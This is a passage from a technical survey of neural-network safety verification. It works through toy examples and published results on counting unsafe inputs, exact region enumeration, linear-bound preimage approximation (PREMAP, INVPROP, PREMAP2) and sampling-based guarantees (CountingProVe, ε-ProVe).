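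Their toy network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output, and a state is unsafe when the output is negative. For the state $(1, 0)$, the units receive 5 and −1 and the output is −5, so the state is unsafe. The square of possible inputs contains both safe and unsafe states, so the procedure first halves it. On the grid with step 0.01, the procedure ends with the 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201 (87.7%) mentioned earlier.

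Without a grid, the splitting may never end. For the two-unit network, we assign points on a cut to the right-hand or upper box. Halving the square at $x_1 = 1/2$ then gives a safe left half. Halving the right half at $x_1 = 3/4$ gives an entirely unsafe box and a mixed strip between $1/2$ and $3/4$. Two halvings along $x_2$ reduce the mixed part of the strip to two squares with side $1/4$, each cut along a diagonal by the boundary of the unsafe region. Quartering such a square gives one safe square, one unsafe square and two smaller squares that the boundary again cuts diagonally. Each round therefore halves the undecided area and doubles the number of undecided squares. After seven rounds, less than 0.1% of the domain is undecided, but that part consists of 256 squares, each of which needs more verifier calls.

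Choosing the cuts differently would not help, since no finite union of boxes has a slanted boundary. Halving can fail even on a boundary parallel to an axis. For example, if the unsafe states are those with $x_1 \ge 1/3$, repeated halving never cuts at exactly $1/3$.

On a grid, the procedure must stop, at the latest when each box contains a single point. Marzari and colleagues argue that using a grid loses nothing in practice, because computers store numbers with finitely many digits anyway. They add that the approach needs no grid if the verifier can handle continuous inputs, but the recursion would still need a grid or some other stopping rule to guarantee that it ends. The count of unsafe points is exact for the grid but only approximates the unsafe area, and the result depends on the step size. For the two-unit network, the true unsafe rate is 31.25%. A grid with step 0.01 has 3,276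 unsafe points, a rate of 32.1%, and a grid with step 0.001 gives 31.34%.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A step of 0.01 gives about 10 billion points for five inputs and $10^{20}$ for ten. The procedure doesn't have to check every point, because it can classify a large box at once if the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but the number of boxes along the boundary also grows exponentially. Marzari and colleagues tested the procedure on networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. With two inputs, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it never finished within 24 hours.

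A yes/no verifier can stop at the first unsafe state, but a count has to classify every box as safe or unsafe. On one of the aircraft networks, a verifier more modern than the tool used for the count found an unsafe state in about 8 seconds, while the count hit the 24-hour limit. To reduce the work, *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) replaces the two verifier calls with linear bounds on the network's output over each box. A box is unsafe if the bounds keep the output inside the unsafe set, and safe if they keep it outside. Tighter bounds make it possible to classify larger boxes, and a graphics processor checks all boxes of one generation at once.

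They illustrate the need for this with a five-input network. If each input needs 12 halvings, they estimate $5 \cdot 2^{12} = 20{,}480$ boxes, which would take 28 hours at 5 seconds each. This looks far too low for a worst case, because halving all five sides 12 times cuts the domain into $2^{60}$ boxes, about $10^{18}$, if none can be decided early.

### Why counting is hard

A counting problem belongs to #P if its answer is the number of candidates that pass some polynomial-time test. Counting unsafe grid points is in #P because each point can be tested by running the network on it and checking the output. A problem in #P is #P-complete if every problem in #P reduces to it in polynomial time. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that #3-SAT is #P-complete. #3-SAT is the problem of counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a formula made of clauses with three terms each. Marzari and colleagues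 show that a method for counting unsafe inputs could also solve #3-SAT, by adapting a proof by Katz and colleagues about the yes/no question of whether any unsafe input exists.

Take the formula "($a$ or $b$ or $c$) and (not $a$ or not $b$ or $c$)", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The reduction turns "not $a$" into $1 - a$, and a clause with terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$ into

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

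which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if all of them are 0. The network's output is the sum over the clauses,

$$y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - 1).$$

If the unsafe condition is $y \ge 2$, an input of zeros and ones is unsafe exactly when it satisfies both clauses. Six of the eight assignments do, all except $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, so six of these inputs are unsafe. Because the network has one unit per clause, a fast method for counting unsafe inputs would also count the solutions of large formulas quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

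The proof assumes that every input is 0 or 1. Marzari and colleagues write that a finer grid can replace this assumption, but the network then needs an extra condition, because $(1/2, 1/2, 1/2)$ also gives $y = 2$ and doesn't correspond to any assignment. It is enough to require $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1) \le 0$ for each input, since the left side is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The unsafe set then consists of isolated points, so its volume is zero. Without the extra condition, the unsafe region fills $2/3$ of the cube, not the $6/8$ that the assignments give. The proof therefore concerns counting on a grid and doesn't settle how hard it is to compute the volume, although computing the volume of even a single polytope is hard when there are many inputs.

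The hard cases also need many inputs, one for each variable of the formula. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, Montúfar's bound on the number of patterns grows only polynomially with layer width.

### The price of an exact list

Zhang and colleagues timed the method of Matoba and Fleuret on the parking network. (Its 20 units form two hidden layers in their main text but a single layer in their appendix.) They computed one exact preimage for each parking lot:

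| Parking lot | Polytopes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3,111 |
| 2 | 20 | 3,197 |
| 3 | 7 | 3,184 |
| 4 | 15 | 3,207 |

The number of polytopes varies almost threefold, while the time varies by about 3%. This suggests that most of the time is spent on sign combinations that turn out to be empty. Twenty units have $2^{20}$ combinations, so each takes about 3 milliseconds on average. The aircraft networks in the same paper, which have 21 units, took almost exactly twice as long on average, as expected if each extra unit doubles the work. At that rate, a network with 30 units would take about 38 days and one with 40 units more than a century. The next networks that Zhang and colleagues tried, with two layers of 64 units, were too large for the exact method.

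But the four preimages together contain only 52 polytopes. If each polytope comes from one pattern, at most 52 of the million patterns occur in the domain, and a method that visits only those would need far less computation.

Several exact enumerators start from any state and compute the inequalities of its activation pattern. They use linear programming to remove the redundant ones. Each remaining inequality that comes from a unit marks a border with a neighbouring region, where usually only that unit has switched. The enumerators cross each border, record the new pattern and repeat the process until they find no new patterns. In the two-unit network, a search from the right-hand triangle first finds the top and bottom triangles, and from there the left one. Unlike the backward method, this search also visits regions that contain no unsafe states, but it never tries a pattern that doesn't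 occur.

Stargalla and colleagues list more than a dozen algorithms that enumerate or count regions exactly. Gaines and Bi's (2026) method moves from one region to a neighbouring one, while Balestriero and LeCun's recursively cuts the regions of one layer along the hyperplanes of the next. Lezeau and colleagues' (2026) method returns explicit unions of polyhedra, and Joyce and Verschelde's handles networks with connections that skip layers.

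Drammis and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, spread the search over many processors to reach larger networks. They claim to have enumerated larger networks than any earlier work. In their experiments the running time depended on the number of regions, so adding processors reduces the running time, but it still grows with the number of regions. They also studied how the dimension of a region's affine map affects the way deeper layers cut the region. In the left-hand triangle of the two-unit network, which is an extreme case, both units are off, so any further layer would receive the same values from every state in the triangle and could not divide it.

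The running time of an enumeration is hard to predict. For networks with two or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor. They also prove that deciding whether such a network has more than one region is NP-hard.

### Fragmentation and memory

An exact list can be much longer than the shape of the region requires. Suppose the two-unit network had a third unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1/2)$, that doesn't affect the output. The unsafe region would be the same, but the line $x_2 = 1/2$ would cut the trapezoid in two, and the list would contain four polytopes instead of three. A program could merge the two halves after checking that their union is convex. If the third unit instead added a hundredth of its value to forward's score, the left edge of the trapezoid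 would bend slightly at $x_2 = 1/2$. The union would no longer be convex, and an exact description would have to keep both parts. A trained network has many units with such small effects.

A network with 300 units and five inputs has about 20 billion patterns by the earlier estimate. Written out in full, each polytope has about 300 rows of six numbers, or roughly 15 kilobytes, so storing one for every pattern would take about 300 terabytes. A program can instead store only the on/off record of each pattern, which takes 38 bytes, and recompute the inequalities when it needs them, but the whole list would still take about 760 gigabytes.

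Counting the polytopes without storing them needs very little memory. A program can go through all possible patterns one by one, use a linear program to test whether each occurs, and add one to a counter if it does. Stargalla and colleagues prove that polynomial space is enough to count regions under three of their six definitions. The running time is still exponential, and the program doesn't produce a list of polytopes that could be used to check a state or block an action.

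## Inner and outer polytopes from linear bounds on the network

Exact methods need a separate polytope for each activation pattern. Linear relaxation avoids this by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines, which bounds the whole network between two affine functions of the state. One polytope can then span many activation patterns, but it will usually miss some unsafe states or include some safe ones.

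### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose that the number $z$ entering a unit stays between $l$ and $u$ for all states in a region. If $l \ge 0$ the unit is always on, and if $u \le 0$ it is always off, so neither case needs an approximation. A unit with $l < 0 < u$ is called unstable, and its output satisfies

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

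The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the unit's input range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid. The lower line matches the ReLU for positive inputs if the slope is 1 and for negative inputs if it is 0, and is too low elsewhere. Each unit can have its own slope.

A program combines these lines by working backwards from the output. For a lower bound on a weighted sum of units, it uses the lower line of every unit with a positive weight and the upper line of every unit with a negative weight. This gives an affine function of the numbers entering those units. The program repeats the step for each earlier layer until it reaches the state. The limits $l$ and $u$ come from the same calculation with the unit itself as the output. The minimum of an affine function over a box is easy to compute, because each input takes its lowest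 value if its coefficient is positive and its highest if it is negative.

A small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows the effect of the slope. A second-layer unit receives $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the two first-layer units receive numbers between −2 and 2, and the lower bound on the sum is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + 2) + 2\alpha(x_1 - x_2).$$

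Its minimum over the square is −2, which equals the true minimum of the sum, when $\alpha = 0$, and −5 when $\alpha = 1$.

### From linear bounds to polytopes

Write the unsafe condition as $K$ inequalities $g_i(x) \ge 0$, where each $g_i$ is a weighted sum of the network's outputs plus a constant. Over a box $B$, linear relaxation gives affine functions with $\underline{g}_i \le g_i \le \overline{g}_i$. It follows that

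$$\{x \in B : \underline{g}_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i\} \;\subseteq\; U \cap B \;\subseteq\; \{x \in B : \overline{g}_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i\}.$$

Each inequality on the left or right describes a half-space, so the lower bounds give an inner polytope and the upper bounds give an outer one. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced the inner construction, and PREMAP, a later framework by Zhang and colleagues, added the outer one.

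In the two-unit network, a state is unsafe when $h_1 + h_2 - 1/2 \ge 0$. Over the whole square, both units receive numbers between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. The lower bound is

$$\alpha_1(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \alpha_2(x_1 - x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Slopes of $(1,1)$ turn this into $2x_1 - 3/2$, so the inner polytope is $x_1 \ge 3/4$. It has area $1/4$ and covers 80% of $U$, and no other slopes cover more. Slopes of $(1,0)$ give the triangle $x_1 + x_2 \ge 3/2$, which has area $1/8$ and covers 40%, and slopes of $(0,0)$ give the empty set. The upper lines are $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$, which reduce the outer condition to $x_1 \ge 0$. The outer polytope is therefore the whole square and gives no information about the policy.

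Splitting the domain tightens the bounds because each unit then has a narrower range of inputs. In the left half, where $x_1 \le 1/2$, both units have inputs between −1 and $1/2$. The upper lines become flatter, and the outer polytope shrinks to $1/4 \le x_1 \le 1/2$. The right half stays fully covered, so the total outer area falls from 1 to $3/4$. A program can also split on the sign of a unit's input, which makes the bounds on that unit exact on both sides of the split.

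| Split | Inner area | Coverage | Outer area | Outer area / area of $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1/4$ | 80% | $1$ | 3.2 |
| $x_1$ at $1/2$ | $1/4$ | 80% | $3/4$ | 2.4 |
| both inputs at $1/2$ | $1/4$ | 80% | $5/12$ | 1.33 |
| sign of $x_1 - x_2$ | $9/32$ | 90% | $2/3$ | 2.13 |
| signs of both units | $5/16$ | 100% | $5/16$ | 1 |

Splitting on both signs recovers the four triangles of the exact method. Cutting inputs can also make the inner approximation exact here. After the cut at $x_1 = 1/2$, cutting the right half at $x_1 = 3/4$ raises coverage to 90%. Cutting the strip $1/2 \le x_1 \le 3/4$ at $x_2 = 1/2$ then raises it to 100%, which boxes alone never reached.

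### How PREMAP chooses its splits and slopes

Cutting each of $d$ inputs in half gives $2^d$ boxes, so a program can't split everywhere. PREMAP keeps its subregions in a priority queue and splits the one with the largest estimated gap in volume between its polytope and its unsafe states. To estimate the gap, it draws $N$ random points from the subregion, counts how many are unsafe and how many lie in the polytope, and multiplies the difference by the subregion's volume over $N$. After the cut at $x_1 = 1/2$, the left half has an outer gap of $1/4$ and the right half one of $3/16$, so PREMAP splits the left half first. For an inner approximation, it splits the right half first because the left half has no gap.

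The user chooses between input splits and ReLU splits. For input splits, PREMAP tries halving each input's range in turn, computes the polytopes for each pair of halves and keeps the best pair. For ReLU splits, it picks the unstable unit whose on and off sides have the most nearly equal volumes, again estimated by counting points. Splitting one input often stabilises several units, while a ReLU split is only sure to stabilise one. But with hundreds of inputs, trying every input split takes too much memory.

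The slopes also need choosing. A point lies in the inner polytope if the smallest of its $K$ lower bounds is at least zero. The share of such points estimates the polytope's volume, but it changes in jumps as the slopes change, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues instead maximise

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(C)}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma\Big(-\ln \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-\underline{g}_i(x_j)}\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

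The logarithm of the sum of exponentials ("log-sum-exp") is a smooth stand-in for the minimum, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ replaces the jump from outside to inside. For an outer approximation, the optimiser minimises the same expression with the upper bounds. On the two-unit network, the smoothed volume is 0.386 for slopes $(1,1)$, 0.382 for $(1,0)$ and 0.378 for $(0,0)$. These are poor estimates of the actual areas ($1/4$, $1/8$ and 0), but they rank the slopes correctly, which is sufficient for the optimisation.

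PREMAP also uses the smoothed volume to compare input cuts. Early in a run, the inner polytopes may be empty for every possible cut, so an ordinary volume estimate is the same for all of them. The smoothed estimate is higher for a cut that brings the polytope's faces closer to the sampled points. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this change reduced the number of inner polytopes by 43.6% and the computing time by 51.0% on average.

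A ReLU split also fixes the sign of the number $z$ that enters the unit. If $z \le 0$, adding $\beta z$ to a lower bound, for any $\beta \ge 0$, keeps it valid. PREMAP optimises $\beta$, a Lagrange multiplier, together with the slopes. The added term is never positive, so it cannot help in the two-unit network, which has a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, it can tighten the bound because it changes the weights on the units in earlier layers. It can cancel some of these weights, which removes the error from those units' relaxations.

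The user can stop after any step and still have a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that, ignoring the randomness of the optimisation, a split never reduces the volume of the inner approximation.

### What PREMAP achieved

On the vehicle-parking network, PREMAP needed 3 or 4 polytopes and 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per parking lot, while the exact method took over 50 minutes. PREMAP's inner coverage was between 0.92 and 0.96, and its outer approximations were 6 to 10% too large. The table below compares these results with those for larger tasks: an aircraft collision avoidance system, and controllers that balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and steer an aircraft back to its leader. The first two rows are averages, and the last three are for the largest domain that Zhang and colleagues tried.

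| Task | Hidden units | Inner polytopes | Coverage | Seconds | Outer polytopes | Ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 20 | 4 | 0.945 | 1.1 | 4 | 1.081 | 1.1 |
| Collision avoidance | 21 | 15 | 0.908 | 10.8 | 1 | 1.041 | 1.0 |
| Pole on a cart | 2 × 64 | 66 | 0.755 | 30.6 | 22 | 1.246 | 11.5 |
| Lunar lander | 2 × 64 | 97 | 0.751 | 76.2 | 90 | 1.249 | 72.3 |
| Rejoining a leader | 2 × 256 | 677 | 0.750 | 589.9 | 43 | 1.244 | 41.5 |

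Most figures in the coverage and ratio columns only reflect the targets at which the program stopped, which were 0.90 and 1.10 for the first two tasks and 0.75 and 1.25 for the controllers. The number of polytopes and the time are more informative. Outer approximations usually took less computation, partly because the sides of each subregion already limit an outer polytope, while an inner one has to fit entirely inside the unsafe region.

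The choice of split affected both the number of polytopes and the running time. On small domains, the pole-balancing controller needed 3 polytopes with input splits and 106 with ReLU splits, and the aircraft controller needed 2 and 226. The lunar lander needed 36 polytopes with input splits and 134 with ReLU splits, but ReLU splitting took 14 seconds and input splitting took 35, because input splitting tries every input.

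Zhang and colleagues also used ReLU splits on a network with six layers of 100 units that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The domain contained every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most a fixed amount, and the task was to find the ones the network still classifies correctly. With changes of up to 0.07 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), Lagrange multipliers reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40. With changes of up to 0.09, they raised coverage from 0.165 to 0.751. For outer approximations, the best multipliers were almost always close to zero and made little difference.

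Arbitrary changes to a small patch were harder to cover. For an 8 × 7 pixel patch in a corner, coverage was only 0.214 after 954 polytopes and 11 minutes, even with multipliers.

### INVPROP: using the unsafe condition to tighten the bounds

The relaxation described so far computes the limits $l$ and $u$ over all states in a subregion, including safe ones. For an outer approximation, only the unsafe states matter, and the limits over those states alone are often tighter. The INVPROP algorithm, from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023), uses these tighter limits.

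INVPROP chooses a direction $c$ and looks for a lower bound on $c^\top x$ over the unsafe states, which gives one face of an outer polytope. If the unsafe outputs are those with $Hy + d \le 0$, then every unsafe state satisfies

$$c^\top x \;\ge\; c^\top x + \gamma^\top (H f(x) + d) \qquad \text{for any } \gamma \ge 0,$$

because the added term is zero or negative. The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole subregion is therefore a valid bound, and linear relaxation gives a lower limit for it. The algorithm adjusts $\gamma$ and the slopes by gradient ascent to raise that limit. It bounds the numbers entering the hidden units in the same way, and uses the new limits to redraw the upper lines and repeat the calculation.

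Repeating the pass tightens the bound on the unsafe states in the left half of the two-unit network's domain. The first pass proves that every unsafe state there has $x_1 \ge 1/4$. In the unsafe states, the inputs to both units then lie between $-3/4$ and $1/2$, instead of between $-1$ and $1/2$. The new upper lines for this narrower range give $x_1 \ge 3/8$, and another round gives $x_1 \ge 7/16$. Each round halves the distance to $x_1 = 1/2$, where the only unsafe states of the left half lie. The outer area falls from $3/4$ towards $1/2$ without any further cuts.

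It cannot fall below $1/2$ without more cuts, because a convex outer approximation always contains the convex hull of $U$, which is the right half of the square. Kotha and colleagues met the same limit with a classifier that can reject unfamiliar inputs. The set of inputs it accepts isn't convex, and the outer set they built from 40 half-spaces was 4.39 times as large as that set. Using a separate polytope for each quadrant of the input space reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds.

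The main test of INVPROP used a controller for an object moving along a line, with the object's position and speed as the state. The goal was to find the states from which the controller would bring the object into a forbidden set up to ten steps later. Chained copies of the network and the dynamics represented the steps. INVPROP's outer polytopes had a ratio of 1.46 and took 17.9 seconds to compute, while the best earlier method had a ratio of 4,021 and took 42.9 seconds. The earlier bounds became looser with every step.

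On a quadrotor with six state variables, the outer box was also far smaller than before. Kotha and colleagues report a 257-fold improvement, but the volumes they list, 0.064 and 0.0000249, differ by a factor of about 2,570, so one of these figures is probably a mistake.

INVPROP's main drawback is that it tightens every layer against every other, so its computing time grows with the square of the network's depth. It also doesn't choose its cuts strategically. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it gave tighter outer bounds than PREMAP on the parking network, with an average ratio of 1.059 against 1.081. On the lunar lander, an updated version of INVPROP reached a ratio of 1.378 with 221 polytopes in 358 seconds, while PREMAP reached 1.247 with 90 polytopes in 50 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining INVPROP's tightening with PREMAP's choice of splits.

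### The 2025 extension of PREMAP

Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, have many more unstable units than the networks above, and PREMAP handles them poorly. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version, PREMAP2. One improvement is that it uses each ReLU split to tighten the bounds on earlier layers and on the inputs. For example, the left half of the two-unit network's domain, where $x_1 \le 1/2$, can be split on the sign of $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. On the side where the first unit is on, $x_2 \ge 1/2$. The second unit then receives $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, so it is off throughout that side and needs no split of its own.

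Björklund and colleagues also changed how the program chooses which unit to split. PREMAP's rule favours equal volumes on both sides, but doesn't account for how much a split would improve the bounds. They tested random combinations of ten rules, and progress was fastest with those that measure the error of a unit's relaxation. PREMAP's rule was associated with slower progress.

PREMAP2 also changes how the random points are drawn. According to Björklund and colleagues, PREMAP draws a fixed set at the start and each split divides it, so after ten successive halvings, 10,000 points leave about ten per subregion. PREMAP2 draws new points when a subregion has too few. It first samples from the whole domain and discards points outside the subregion. When too many points are discarded, it switches to hit-and-run, a random walk that repeatedly picks a direction and moves to a random position on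 the line through the current point in that direction. Users can also weight the points so that likely or dangerous states count for more.

With ReLU splits, PREMAP2 was at least ten times faster than PREMAP on the control tasks. Björklund and colleagues also tested both programs on images of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects, with patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels that an attacker could change freely. With a ten-minute limit, PREMAP2 completed three times as many of the non-trivial cases as PREMAP.

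### Proved containment and estimated volume

Showing that the unsafe share is small requires an outer approximation of $U$. With both inputs halved, the outer polytopes of the two-unit network give an upper bound of $5/12$, about 41.7%, on the unsafe share of the square. The inner polytopes give only a lower bound of 25%. An inner approximation of the safe states would work equally well, because the unsafe states must then lie in the rest of the domain.

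PREMAP includes a check of this second kind for quantitative properties. The program grows an inner approximation of the states with the required outputs. It returns "true" once the approximation fills at least a share $p$ of the domain, "false" if it has split every unstable unit and the share is still below $p$, and "unknown" if it runs out of iterations. Zhang and colleagues verified such properties with $p = 0.9$ in 5.6 seconds for collision avoidance, 12.1 seconds for the pole and 429 seconds for the lunar lander.

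They state that the check is sound. It is sound only if every state in the approximation has the required output and the approximation's actual volume is at least $p$ times the domain's.

Containment follows directly from the linear bounds when the program splits only on inputs. It can fail after a ReLU split in a deep layer, where the boundary between on and off is bent. Zhang and colleagues write that any linear function between the unit's lower and upper bounds can serve as the dividing plane. But some states on the "off" side of such a plane may have the unit on, and bounds that assume it is off can fail there. For example, take a single input $x$ between −1 and 1 and a second-layer unit that receives $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1/4$. The output, $1/8 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, must be at least zero, which is true when $x \le 3/8$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the lower bound on $z$ is $x/2 - 1/4$, which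 puts every $x \le 1/2$ on the off side. If the unit were off, the output would be $1/8$, so the returned interval would extend to $1/2$ and include inputs between $3/8$ and $1/2$, where the output is negative.

Requiring the upper bound on $z$ to be at most zero on the off side would restore the guarantee but reduce coverage somewhat. Björklund and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the unit's true sign as a condition in their definition, although the resulting sets are not always polytopes.

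A shortcut in PREMAP2 raises a similar concern. If all sampled points fall on one side of a possible split, the program assumes the unit always stays on that side, and the published pseudocode continues with a single region. Dropping the other side only reduces coverage for an inner approximation, but for an outer approximation it is sound only if that side contains no states, which sampling can't prove.

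The volume is the weaker part of the soundness claim. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the algorithm compares the exact volume with the threshold, but the algorithm calls a routine named EstimateVolume, and elsewhere in the paper they estimate volumes from random points. They argue that sampling doesn't affect the guarantee because it only guides the splits. That is true of its use in the priority queue, but the estimate also determines whether the volume passes the threshold check. If the threshold is 90% and the polytopes fill 89.5% of the domain, an estimate from 10,000 uniform random points will reach the threshold about one time in twenty. The algorithm repeats the comparison after every refinement, which gives it more chances to stop too early. If it uses the same points to optimise the slopes, the estimate will also tend to be too high.

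The reported final shares leave little room for such errors, at 90.8% for collision avoidance and 90.0% for both the pole and the lunar lander. The argument would hold with exact volumes, which the program could add up because the polytopes don't overlap. These tasks have at most eight inputs, so computing exact volumes may well be feasible. With sampled volumes, "true" means only that the property probably holds.

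PREMAP2 reports this uncertainty as a confidence interval, computed by bootstrapping. It resamples its points with replacement many times, recomputes the volumes and derives the interval from their spread. With 2,000 points per subregion, the 90% intervals for the coverage were less than one percentage point wide in most tasks. But bootstrapping fails when every point falls inside the approximation, because every resample then gives exactly 100%. Even if all of 2,000 independent points fall inside, up to 0.15% of the region could still lie outside, at 95% confidence. In one of the digit experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a leading verifier could not decide whether any image in the domain was misclassified, while PREMAP returned two polytopes with an estimated coverage of 100%. Zhang and colleagues qualify this estimate with "up to sampling error", and it doesn't by itself rule out a misclassified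 image.

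## Boxes with a statistical guarantee

Between 2023 and 2025, Luca Marzari and colleagues at the University of Verona developed three methods that rely more on random sampling and less on proof than PREMAP does. CountingProVe returns a bound on the violation rate, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe return boxes. The results can be wrong, but the user sets the maximum probability of error in advance.

### CountingProVe: keep a random half

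An exact count of the whole domain takes too long for most networks, so CountingProVe counts only a small part of it exactly. The program draws random states, keeps the unsafe ones and cuts the domain at their median along one input, which puts about half of them on each side. A coin toss decides which side to keep. The program then cuts the remaining part along the next input, and continues until an exact counter can handle what is left. After $s$ cuts, its estimate of the violation rate is

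$$2^{\,s-\beta} \cdot v \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{s} \alpha_i,$$

where $v$ is the violation rate of the final part, $\alpha_i$ is the share of the volume that the $i$-th cut kept, and $\beta$ is a small safety margin. The product converts $v$ into a share of the whole domain, and $2^s$ makes up for the discarded halves. The program repeats all of this $t$ times and returns the smallest estimate.

In the two-unit network, the median of the unsafe states along $x_1$ is $27/32$. The part to the right of it is entirely unsafe and has area $5/32$, and the part to the left contains the other $5/32$ of unsafe area. Without the margin, each side gives an estimate of $2 \times 5/32 = 5/16$, the true rate. A cut at $x_1 = 1/2$ would be much worse, because the left half gives an estimate of 0 and the right half gives $5/8$, although their average is still $5/16$.

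Marzari and colleagues prove that the returned number is a correct lower bound on the violation rate with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\beta t}$. An unsafe state remains after $s$ coin tosses with probability $2^{-s}$, wherever the cuts are made, so the average estimate is $2^{-\beta}$ times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random number exceeds $c$ times its average with probability at most $1/c$. A single estimate is therefore too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$, and the smallest of $t$ estimates is too high only if all of them are. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, the confidence is $1 - 2^{-7}$, about 99.2%. Badly placed cuts, or too few sampled violations to find the median, lower the bound but don't make it invalid.

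An upper bound comes from running the same procedure on the safe states and subtracting the result from 1. Marzari and colleagues give the resulting interval the same confidence as each of its bounds. But the two probabilities of error add up, so the proof supports only 98.4% confidence for the interval. Raising $t$ from 350 to 383 would restore 99%.

A larger margin $\beta$ makes the interval much wider. For a network with an exact violation rate of 55.22%, $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$ repetitions gave an interval from 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. With $\beta = 1.5$, five repetitions are enough for 99% confidence and took 32 seconds, but the interval ran from 19.39% to 84.35%. Nearly all of that width comes from the margin, since $2^{-1.5} \times 55.22\%$ is 19.5%. Using more samples to find the median narrows the interval. With $\beta = 0.02$, it was 13.8 percentage points wide with 500,000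 samples, 3.4 with 1.5 million and about 2.2 with 5 million.

CountingProVe is less useful for networks that are almost always safe. Even with perfect cuts, a margin of $\beta = 0.02$ lowers a safe rate of 100% to 98.6%, so the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.4%. For five aircraft networks that never violate the tested property, the upper bounds were between 2.26% and 2.88%. The lower bounds also become relatively loose when the violation rate is small. In their paper on faster counting, Marzari and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.093% for an aircraft network whose exact rate is 0.15%.

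### How many random points a box needs

CountingProVe doesn't show where the unsafe states are. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe look for boxes that consist almost entirely of unsafe states, and test each box by running the network on random points inside it. Suppose that the required purity is $R$ and a box has a lower purity $p$. The probability that $n$ independent, uniformly drawn points are all unsafe is $p^n$, which is less than $R^n$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, it is enough to choose

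$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, this requires 44 points for a purity of 0.9, 459 for 0.99 and 4,603 for 0.999. When $R$ is close to 1, $n$ is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/(1-R)$, so halving the permitted impurity doubles the number of points. Raising the confidence takes fewer extra points than raising the purity. At a purity of 0.99, reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 229 points. $n$ doesn't depend on the number of inputs, the size of the network or the shape of the unsafe region.

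Both methods take this formula from work by the statistician Samuel Wilks, who published a result on "tolerance limits" in 1942. It concerns the share of a population that lies above the smallest of $n$ random draws. For a continuous quantity, this share is below $x$ only if all $n$ draws come from the top $x$ of the population, which happens with probability $x^n$. The share is therefore at least $R$ with probability

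$$n \int_R^1 x^{n-1}\,dx = 1 - R^n.$$

If the quantity is a network output that is positive in safe states, and the smallest of 459 sampled outputs is positive, one can claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box is safe.

The confidence $1-\delta$ is the minimum probability that the test rejects a box below the required purity. For example, if 1,000 candidate boxes all have a purity of 98.9%, about six will pass a 459-point test for 99%, and all of those will be below the required purity. The RF-ProVe paper by Marzari and colleagues states that a box that passes has the required purity with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports.

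### ε-ProVe: cut until all samples agree

ε-ProVe starts with the whole domain as its first box and runs the network on $n$ random points in it. An extra output node combines the network's scores into one number, which is negative in unsafe states. The smallest and largest sampled values form an estimated output range. If the whole range is non-negative, the box goes on a list of safe boxes, and if it is negative, on a list of unsafe ones. Otherwise the program cuts the box in two and tests both parts. It leaves out any box that is still mixed when it reaches a minimum size.

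The range that ε-ProVe estimates always lies inside the true range, whereas linear relaxation gives a range that contains it. ε-ProVe can therefore miss a rare exception inside a box, but it needs no bounds on the hidden units and works with any activation function.

Marzari and colleagues state the guarantee for safe regions and note that the unsafe case follows directly. Reversing the sign of the extra output makes Wilks's result apply to the largest sampled value instead of the smallest, and the same test then shows that at least a share $R$ of the box is unsafe. Together, the lists of safe and unsafe boxes bound the violation rate from above and below, and the volumes in each list can simply be added because the boxes don't overlap. On one aircraft network, the safe boxes filled 97.47% of the domain. With $R = 0.995$, at least 97.0% of the domain is then safe, so the violation rate is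 at most 3.0%. Sampling a million random states gave an estimate of about 0.75%.

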